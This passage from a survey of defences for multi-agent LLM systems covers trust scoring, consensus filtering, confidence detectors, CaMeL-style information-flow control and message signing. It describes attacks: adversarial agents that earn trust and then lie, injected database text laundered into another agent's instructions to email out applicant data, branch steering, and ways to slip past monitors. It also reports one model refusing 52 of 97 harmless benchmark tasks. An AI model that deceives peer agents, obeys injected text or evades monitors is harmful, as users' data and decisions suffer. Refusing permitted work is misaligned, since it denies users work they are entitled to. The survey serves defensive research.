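Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{(1-s)\,w}{1-(1-s)(1-w)}$$

In a complete network with one attacker and four honest agents, equal weights give the attacker $w = 0.25$. With $s = 0.1$, the honest agents settle at $0.225/0.325 = 0.69$, so they favour D. If they give the attacker a weight of only 0.05, they settle at $0.045/0.145 = 0.31$ and keep favouring A. Two attackers who both argue for D have the same effect as one with a weight of 0.5, and the honest agents settle at 0.82.

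If $s = 0$, the formula becomes $w/w = 1$, and the attacker wins completely at any weight above zero, because every round moves the honest agents closer to the attacker and nothing pulls them back. A low weight only slows this. At $w = 0.05$, the honest agents reach 0.14 after three rounds and 0.40 after ten, so stopping the discussion early is itself a defence.

Stubbornness can also keep agents from adopting a correct answer, because the equation has no term for who is right. If the only agent with the correct answer never changes it, and $s = 0.5$ and $w = 0.25$, that agent can pull the others only to 0.20, exactly as far as an attacker could. Abedini and colleagues also point out that a stubborn but incompetent honest agent gains too much influence over the result.

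The agents in the experiments argued in ordinary language for ten rounds and reported how likely they thought each option was. They did not compute the equation themselves. The experimenters fitted it to the agents' reports afterwards. Across six models and two sets of questions, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions. When the experimenters fitted it only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three, though opinions that have already settled are easy to predict.

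Weights cannot help an agent that hears only from the attacker. In a star network, the outer agents exchange messages only with the central agent, so they are all in this position when the attacker is at the centre. Abedini and colleagues measured the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, using questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. In groups of six, the share was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a complete network and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star.

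### Trust that agents have to earn

A defender needs evidence of which agents are unreliable before reducing their influence. The trust-adaptive defence in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* gets this evidence from questions whose answers the system's owner already knows. Each agent answers before reading any messages, and the owner grades that answer, so an honest agent doesn't lose trust because others misled it. The owner then attaches the sender's trust score to every message and prompts the recipients to follow the trust-weighted tally instead of a simple majority.

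Abedini and colleagues tested two ways of setting the trust scores, and a combination of both. In the warm-up version, the agents first answer ten test questions. Each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64 and 20% gives only 0.04. The scores then stay fixed. In the version with random checks, all agents start at 0.5, and the owner adjusts their scores after a random fifth of the real questions. The table shows their attack success rate, which is again the share of honest agents that the attacker turns from right to wrong.

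| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary attacker, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up and random checks | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

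The adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. Fixed trust scores then help the attacker, because the honest agents are prompted to believe it. Random checks undo much of this effect, but with three of the five models the attack still succeeds more often than against an undefended group. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, because a real attacker would not normally know which questions belong to the warm-up.

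An attacker could get around that by answering nearly everything correctly and lying only when it matters. If the owner checks a fifth of the questions, a single lie has an 80% chance of going unchecked, and it comes from an agent with a high trust score. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who target specific decisions may call for other methods. The defence also needs questions that have known answers and resemble the real ones, which are easier to find for routine work than for a one-off decision.

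A judge model can replace the known answers. In the method of Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, a judge gives each final answer a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The system then updates the agent's credibility $C_i$ from its contribution $c_i$:

$$C_i \leftarrow C_i\,(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r)$$

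The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of each step. With $\eta = 0.5$, if an agent contributed 0.4 to a completely wrong answer, its credibility falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A coordinator model receives these scores when it combines the agents' next answers. If the agents do not communicate, the system can replace the judge's estimate with the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much difference an agent makes to every possible subgroup. For agents that communicate, this would mean rerunning the discussion for every subgroup.

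This approach can work even when most agents are adversarial, because a few credible agents can outweigh the rest. With one to four adversaries in a group of five, accuracy on mathematics and statistics questions stayed at about 31%, while simpler ways of combining answers never exceeded 24%. But on school mathematics problems, plain majority voting did better than credibility scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in estimating contributions. Voting did surprisingly well against adversarial majorities partly because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer, which a determined attacker would not do.

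The method does not guarantee accurate scores, and it depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge, accuracy on the school problems fell by 54% for the best-performing group. They also ask whether a judge good enough to grade the group reliably might do better to answer the questions itself.

### Judging agents within a single discussion

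Past performance says nothing about an agent that an attacker took over a minute ago. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, use only the current discussion and work backwards from its outcome. A separate language model labels each message by its effect on the recipient's next reply: 1 if the reply builds on it, −1 if the reply contradicts it and 0 if it made little difference. An agent's last reply scores 1 if it agrees with the group's final decision and −1 if it does not. For earlier rounds, the score passes backwards from recipients to senders:

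$$\mathrm{Score}(i) = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\mathrm{Score}(j)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the label of the message from $i$ to $j$, and $k_i$ is the number of recipients. The system averages each agent's scores over all rounds. If an agent's average differs from the other agents' averages by a mean of at least 1.5, the system cuts off that agent's messages.

Suppose the five agents form a complete network, no agent changes sides and A wins three to two. Each honest agent scores 1 and each adversarial agent scores −1. An adversarial agent's score differs by 2 from those of the three honest agents and by 0 from its partner's. The average difference is exactly 1.5, so the system flags it. An honest agent's score differs from the others by an average of only 1.

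The method does worse when the attack succeeds. Suppose one honest agent switches to D in the second of three rounds, and D wins. The attackers now score 1 because they agree with the final decision. The agent that switched scores 0.33, and the two honest agents that kept their answer score −1. Each of those two differs from the other four agents by 1.33 on average, while each attacker differs by 1.17. The system flags no agent, and a slightly lower threshold would silence the two that were right.

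The published tests each had only one attacker. Attacking one of five GPT-4o agents lowered accuracy on academic questions from 89% to 76%, and the defence raised it to 86%. The method identified the attacker 91% of the time. Passing scores backwards improved detection. In a test with five kinds of attack, detection fell from 92% to 86% when Wu and colleagues judged agents only by the labels on their own messages. They chose the threshold of 1.5 because it performed best in their experiments, so detection may be less reliable elsewhere.

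Each agent can decide for itself whose replies to use, without a central scorer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, Self-Anchored Consensus, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. A Byzantine fault is one where part of a system may behave in any way, including lying. Each agent writes an answer and scores it for correctness from 0 to 1. In every round, it also scores its neighbours' replies and discards up to $F$ of the worst, but only those that score lower than its own. It then revises its answer using the remaining replies.

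For example, suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If $F$ is 2, the agent discards the answers it scored 0.6 and 0.4. A sender gains nothing by claiming to be certain, because only the recipient's score counts.

The method's guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours. The second is that the network has enough links that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside its group. Under these conditions, every agent keeps at least one neighbour's reply after filtering, and none of the replies it keeps scores lower than the worst reply from a reliable agent. The remaining links also allow at least one agent's information to reach all the others.

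A complete network of five agents meets the second condition for $F = 2$, which covers the two attackers in the example. The five-agent tree fails it even for $F = 1$, because agents 4 and 5 have only one neighbour each.

The guarantee concerns scores, though, and an agent may score a persuasive lie higher than the truth. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent can give correct replies low scores, discard them and keep its wrong answer. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore has a similar weakness to the message checkers, but each agent does its own checking, so no single mistake affects everyone. Each agent also makes one model call at the start and two in each round, so five agents need 35 calls for three rounds.

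Lee and colleagues compared Self-Anchored Consensus with the method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, which relies on the confidence that agents report. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics alongside three adversarial agents that always claimed full confidence. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with the older method.

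However, all four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so a plain vote on all the agents' first answers would have been right every time, by four to three. Discussion is more useful when some honest agents are weaker. In groups that combined two sizes of Qwen model with one adversary, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%. In all these tests, the adversaries only replayed a weak model's answers, so the results do not show how well the method resists agents that argue skilfully.

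### Confidence and noise

A model's own uncertainty provides another clue. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step $k$ it gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_k(v)$. The entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure the model is:

$$H_k = -\sum_v p_k(v)\log p_k(v)$$

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) gives each message a confidence score based on the entropy of its tokens, which is higher when the model is less certain which token to choose. For example, a 99-to-1 split in probability between two tokens has an entropy of 0.06, and an even split has 0.69. The score uses the average of only the highest entropies in the message, so that many routine words do not hide a few uncertain ones. The system then either withholds messages that score below a threshold or attaches the score and tells recipients to give less weight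 to uncertain messages.

With Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, an obvious attack lowered accuracy from 65% to 21.4%, and the confidence defence raised it to 62.4%. Three stealthier attacks lowered accuracy to an average of 38.8%, and the defence raised it to 52.7%. Zhang and colleagues designed these three to fool detectors that use text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a message's meaning. They did not test an attacker who tried to raise the model's confidence, as measured by its token probabilities.

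The method offers no guarantees, because it assumes that a model is less certain when it writes hostile text. An honest agent may also be unsure when a question is hard, and pruning its message would remove useful doubt. The defender also needs token probabilities that the attacker cannot fake, so the method cannot be used with agents that run on someone else's computers.

Confidence also becomes less useful for spotting attackers over successive rounds. Zhang and colleagues measured how well it separated attackers from honest agents, apparently on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Against the stealthier attacks, the score fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third, as honest agents repeated the attackers' claims and became less certain. When the system pruned low-confidence messages from the start, the score was still 0.75 in the third round.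 Attacks succeeded more often when agents had more links, 18% of the time in a chain and 48% in a complete network. Dense connections therefore weaken this defence, although they help Self-Anchored Consensus.

Randomised smoothing deliberately adds noise to a neural network's inputs to make it less sensitive to small changes in them. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents that must agree on a number between 0 and 1, such as a position. Before an agent moves, it queries its model for the next value many times, each time adding a little random noise to its own number and its neighbours'. It then drops the most extreme outputs and averages the rest. The agents also check their neighbours' reported numbers by querying them repeatedly in the same way.

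Suppose the possible outputs fall into several regions. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy query lands in the most likely region, and $p_B$ an upper limit for the second most likely. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most likely region stays the same as long as the total change $\delta$ that attackers make to the inputs satisfies

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

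where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the limit is 0.13. A neighbour that reports 0.6 instead of 0.5 cannot change the most likely region, but the guarantee does not cover one that reports 0.9.

Hu and colleagues simulated ten GPT-3.5 agents in a ring, some of them malicious. The attack left the normal agents an average of 0.125 from where they would otherwise have ended up, and smoothing reduced that distance to 0.013. However, the formula covers only the most likely region, and the agents act on an average that may lie outside it. Repeated queries also do little against a neighbour that gives the same false answer every time. The most important limit for the five-agent vote is that the guarantee does not extend to an argument for D, because words have no obvious equivalent of a change of 0.13.

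### When honest agents make the same mistakes

The 10.4% failure rate at the start assumed that the honest agents switch independently. If all three run on the same model and read the same argument, they may well switch together. In the extreme case, either all three switch or none does, and the group fails 20% of the time. Excluding the attackers then makes no difference, because their votes never decide the result.

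*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) works out the range between these extremes. If each of three voters is right with probability $p$, above one half, the majority is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$ when their errors are independent, and only $p$ when the voters are identical. For $p = 0.8$, this is a fall from 89.6% to 80%. A general formula in *Odds Law* (2026) converts the correlation $\gamma$ between $n$ voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

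$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. In the trading forecasts that *Unanimously Bullish* examined, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

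Shared weaknesses also limit the benefit of adding honest agents. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four agents to eight, because each honest agent heard from more honest neighbours. But if an argument persuades any copy of a model 60% of the time, adding copies makes it more likely that most of them will vote for the wrong answer, even if the attacker has no vote.

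Using different models should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they are more accurate or share characteristics. It also found nearly complete overlap between two models with no publicly known connection. As models improve, a group from different developers may therefore become less diverse than it appears.

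A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same pattern in panels of models that grade other models' answers, and established methods of combining their verdicts did not close the gap. These tests involved no attackers, so they show how much accuracy voting can lose through ordinary errors alone.

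For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the votes didn't show which one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting votes. The group then faces the difficulty of judging content again, unless it can check an answer against something outside the discussion, such as the text of the law.

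## Limits on actions and data flow enforced by software

Message checks and weighted votes work only if something can recognise a bad message or an unreliable sender. Other defences limit what can happen when hostile text does fool a model. In the earlier example, agent 4 can send email and reads a page with an instruction to forward the user's files. If ordinary software decides whether that email goes out, the decision does not depend on how convincing the page was.

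*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make this decision. Access control either allows or blocks an agent's use of a tool or file. If agent 4 needs email for its job, access control can't allow its harmless emails while blocking one that carries stolen files. Information-flow control tracks data through the system, so the decision can depend on where the contents of the email came from.

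### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, building on software developer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises the pattern as a privileged model that can call tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program, and an interpreter runs it.

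Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to Julie. The privileged model, or planner, sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It might write:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Julie", body=summary)
```

The interpreter reads the file and gives the text to the quarantined model, whose reply becomes the value of `summary`. The planner receives neither the notes nor the reply. If an attacker has added a line to the notes with an instruction to send the user's files, the line may affect the quarantined model, but that model can only write a bad summary. The program has no step that sends files, and nothing in the notes can add one.

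This property is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that an agent's tool calls can follow only a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the file is empty, tell the user". Untrusted data can determine which branch runs but can't create a new one. Unlike training a model to ignore injected instructions, this protection doesn't depend on how the model reacts to them.

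Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values that the plan uses. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the address at the top of the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can then choose the recipient without changing the plan. CaMeL addresses this with labels and policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain such labels with two marks, $U$ for untrusted and $S$ for secret. A value that a program computes from $x$ and $y$ carries the marks of both:

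$$L(f(x,y)) = L(x) \cup L(y)$$

The interpreter labels data by its origin rather than its content, so if the notes are untrusted and secret, the summary is too, even if it contains nothing sensitive. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. One policy might reject any email address that comes from untrusted data, and another might stop secret data from going to people who aren't allowed to read it.

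The tracking has to cover every route by which one value can influence another, and Garby and colleagues found two that CaMeL misses. First, a variable can reveal secret data by staying unchanged. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. Second, the loop that restarts failed programs runs outside the interpreter. Each blocked attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and an attacker can collect these facts over many attempts.

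Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such gaps. They used a computer to prove that secret or untrusted data cannot influence results labelled as independent of it, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Programmers can allow other exceptions, but only by writing them explicitly into the program.

### Three protected agents in an unprotected system

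CaMeL protects a single agent from its environment. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether this protection holds when CaMeL agents work together. They studied hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools, and each child treats its parent as its user.

One of their systems had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. Each ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and the experimenters planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The run then went as follows:

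1. The database agent's planner wrote a query. The result, including the planted instruction, went into a variable that the planner never saw.
2. The orchestrator's program received the result and had its quarantined model summarise it, again out of its planner's sight.
3. The same program pasted the summary into a request to send it to Julie, and called the notification agent with that text.
4. The notification agent treated the whole text as its user's request. Its planner therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

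The attack did not change the first two agents' programs. The notification agent followed a plan based on what it treated as its user's instruction, so no agent broke its own rule. The system failed because untrusted data became a trusted instruction as it passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

Protecting each agent still stops attacks that must change the plan of the agent reading the hostile text. The OMNI-Leak attack uses text in public data to make a database agent query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL because the text never reached the database agent's planner.

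### When the guarantee carries over

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this failure can occur in any hierarchy with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that an agent can return a tool's result to whoever asked for it and use the result of one call in the next, both of which are ordinary abilities. Some request will then cause untrusted data to end up in an agent's instructions, so the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it.

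In the proof, X is an agent that has the untrusted tool. Because there are at least two agents, X has a child or a parent. If X has a child, some request makes X call the tool and then pass the result to the child in an instruction. If X has a parent, some request makes the parent ask X for the tool's result and then call X again with that result in the instruction. In both cases, untrusted data affects the plan that an agent writes.

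Under these assumptions, the guarantee carries over only if the system has a single agent or no untrusted tools, so it doesn't cover most systems people would want to build. The theorem doesn't imply that every request is dangerous, or show how often an attack would work. It suggests a remedy, which is to pass the results agents need from one another separately from the instructions.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

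Multi-CaMeL, the method that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, gives each call to a child agent two parts. The child's planner reads the `message`, but it can't see the values in `variables`. In the example, the orchestrator's program would contain:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner writes a program that fetches `summary` when it runs and puts it into a Slack message. Julie may see the planted instruction in her message, but it doesn't reach the planner.

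The interpreter blocks any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output, so the method doesn't rely on the orchestrator's planner to sort the two kinds of content correctly. The interpreter also keeps labels on variables as they pass between agents, so a policy can apply across the whole system.

The guarantee extends down the hierarchy from the top agent. That agent's plan and the messages it sends to its children depend only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the children's plans do too, and so on down to the lowest agents. This argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependence on tool output. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the weakness involving values that stay the same, but it avoids the other leak because it doesn't restart failed programs.

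### What the attack tests add

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with 35 goals for injected instructions. They divided the tools for each kind of task among two to four agents and added an orchestrator. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 949 runs, with no security policies switched on:

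| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is a difference of about nine successful attacks, all on two older models, in 4,745 runs, so by itself it shows very little. Even with no successes in 949 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 0.4%. The attacks were also fairly weak. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and the injected texts in the published transcripts are generic and don't try to exploit the handover between agents.

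The job applicant example is better evidence for multi-CaMeL. It shows that an attack can get past individual CaMeL whenever a program pastes tool results into another agent's instructions, and an attacker who knows this can target that weakness. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL in the benchmark used it. How often they succeeded depended on how the planners happened to write their programs, which could change with the next model or task.

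Yin (2026) argues in *The Same Zero* that an attack success rate of zero can mean different things for different defences. Yin compared a warning in the system prompt with a software gate that allowed high-risk tools only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. No attack succeeded against either, even when the attacker adapted. With the gate, the model still tried to use a forbidden tool in 53% of the adaptive attacks, but the gate blocked it every time. With the warning, the result depended entirely on how the model responded. The warning also stopped all the legitimate actions in the test, while the gate stopped none.

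### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured task success in the absence of attacks, using MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator divides among four other agents. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that were impossible because data were missing, and used the remaining 112.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi |
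|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the loss comes from CaMeL, which lowered scores by an average of 22 points on AssetOpsBench and 24 on MultiAgentDojo. Multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 3 and 9 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this further loss modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but less so for GPT-4.1, which lost another 16 and 13 points. The margins of error are mostly 6 to 10 points, so Flash Lite's apparent gain from multi-CaMeL on AssetOpsBench is probably noise. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks even without an attack, perhaps because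 they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Stronger models generally lost less, probably because they are better at predicting what a program will need. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so the experimenters had to add descriptions of each tool's output format. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the need for a step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when it was too late to add the step. In other cases, a child agent couldn't find the data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, which the parent's program used without detecting the substitution.

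These figures probably understate the loss of task success in practice. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL's task success dropped severely on the paper's 60 new tasks, all of which require such changes.

Security policies further reduce the number of tasks completed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had none switched on. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks in its comparison.

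An agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda did better, scoring 36 of 48, even though its restrictions were always on. Its planner can endorse a piece of untrusted data, meaning it declares in advance that the program may use that data for a sensitive action. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

### How restrictive labels spread

An agent with a memory keeps the labels of everything it reads. After it has read one secret document, the software has to treat its later messages as secret too, and those messages pass the label on to other agents. This is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without language models. They generated tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one,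 any of which a policy might block.

With five agents and four sensitive calls, about 5 percentage points more of the calls carried a sensitive label in a star network than in an ideal network, where agents that need each other's data exchange it directly. The difference was about 4 points in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. A complete network had no such label creep, because no agent had to relay data meant for another. However, Pan and colleagues found the most unsafe behaviour in complete networks.

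Using more agents also reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But adding agents creates more links to monitor, from 10 in a complete network of 5 agents to 190 in one of 20. Even the ideal network didn't prevent label creep altogether, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to lower a label.

### Signatures, permissions and boundary checks

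Developers can also add simpler controls around existing agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four such controls in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 texts for each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used the highest success rate among the three models.

The first control is message signing, in which each agent attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to its messages, and recipients set aside anything unsigned. The second checks the format and length of each message at every agent's boundary and uses a small classifier to look for instructions. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires. The fourth monitors communication for unusual patterns. The table shows attack success rates by entry point. The last column covers attacks that make the orchestrator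 spread the damage, for example by sending work to the wrong agent.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Pattern monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
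| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together lowered overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the last row give a weighted average of 3.2%, so one of the published figures must be wrong, though the reduction is large either way. Paul and Nandy don't explain why the boundary checks had no effect on messages between agents, which the checks were supposed to cover.

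A valid signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. In the job applicant example, the orchestrator's message to the notification agent would have carried a valid signature. Signing therefore stops impostors, but it doesn't stop legitimate agents from passing on hostile text. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop from 31% to 2.8% to injected instructions being unable to forge signatures, which suggests that many of their test messages were forgeries.

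*PCM* (2026) assumes that the attacker fully controls the sender, so a separate service, not the agents, logs what happens during a run and signs the log. Recipients can then distinguish a tool result that came through a trusted gateway from one that an agent merely reported.

Role-scoped tools blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, because software enforces the restriction rather than the prompt. But they lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs only from 43% to 34%, since an agent can still misuse the tools it has. *DelegateGuard* (2026) narrows permissions further by tying them to the purpose of the delegated task.

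The controls add only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages. The boundary checks use a trained detector, a classifier with a false positive rate of 2.3%. If this rate applies to each message independently, about 30% of 15-message jobs will have at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy don't report how many tasks the protected system completed. Their attack texts were fixed, and an attacker who adapted them to the filter would probably do better.

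### False data, poor policies and other structures

Restrictions on actions can't stop an agent from acting on false data that it is permitted to use. In both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent, the user had asked it to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the right plan and read the intended file. Without endorsement, the software would have blocked both the false payment and the real one.

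An attacker can also use false data to choose which branch of its plan an agent follows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it writes branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. This attack, which they call branch steering, didn't violate control-flow integrity because the click was in the plan. Checking the page's code or asking a second model didn't reliably prevent such attacks.

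Persuasion in a voting group works similarly. Suppose each honest agent's plan is to read its neighbours' arguments, choose an answer and vote for it. The quarantined model reads the argument for D and chooses D, and the program casts that vote as planned. A policy that kept untrusted text from influencing the vote would make the discussion pointless.

How well a policy works also depends on who or what writes it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a system called ControlValve, in which a language model lists the permitted sequences of calls and writes rules for each step before the task starts. If a rule is too loose, the gap stays open for the whole task. Rules that are too strict can block outside instructions that agents sometimes need to follow, such as a tool's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests asking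 a person to approve such cases.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. The five voting agents don't form such a hierarchy, even when their links make a tree, because neighbours send messages in both directions and none acts as another's user. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect that the method could extend to agents with several parents if each new parent starts a fresh session. Otherwise, an agent could carry untrusted text in its memory from one conversation to the next.

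They leave open how to protect agents that talk as equals or share a memory. They propose that information should not become more trusted by passing from one agent to another. In a shared memory, this would mean storing a trust label with every entry and making every agent's software respect it. A company can do that for its own agents but cannot enforce it on agents that other firms run.

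## Trained detectors added to unchanged agents

A trained detector can check for bad arguments that software limits don't block, or for the agents that make them. Someone has to train the detector, and the training data largely determine which attacks it can catch. But the agents stay unchanged, so developers often present detectors as easy to attach. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, for example, claims "plug-and-play deployment".

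### How G-Safeguard finds suspicious agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of agents as a graph, with agents as nodes and communication channels as links. After each round, a ready-made model turns the agents' messages into embeddings, lists of hundreds of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each node holds the embedding of what its agent has written so far, and each link holds the embedding of the messages sent along it.

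A graph neural network then updates each agent's list using its neighbours' lists. In layer $l$, the list $h_i$ of agent $i$ becomes

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGR}_{j \in N(i)}\ \psi\left(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}\right)\right)$$

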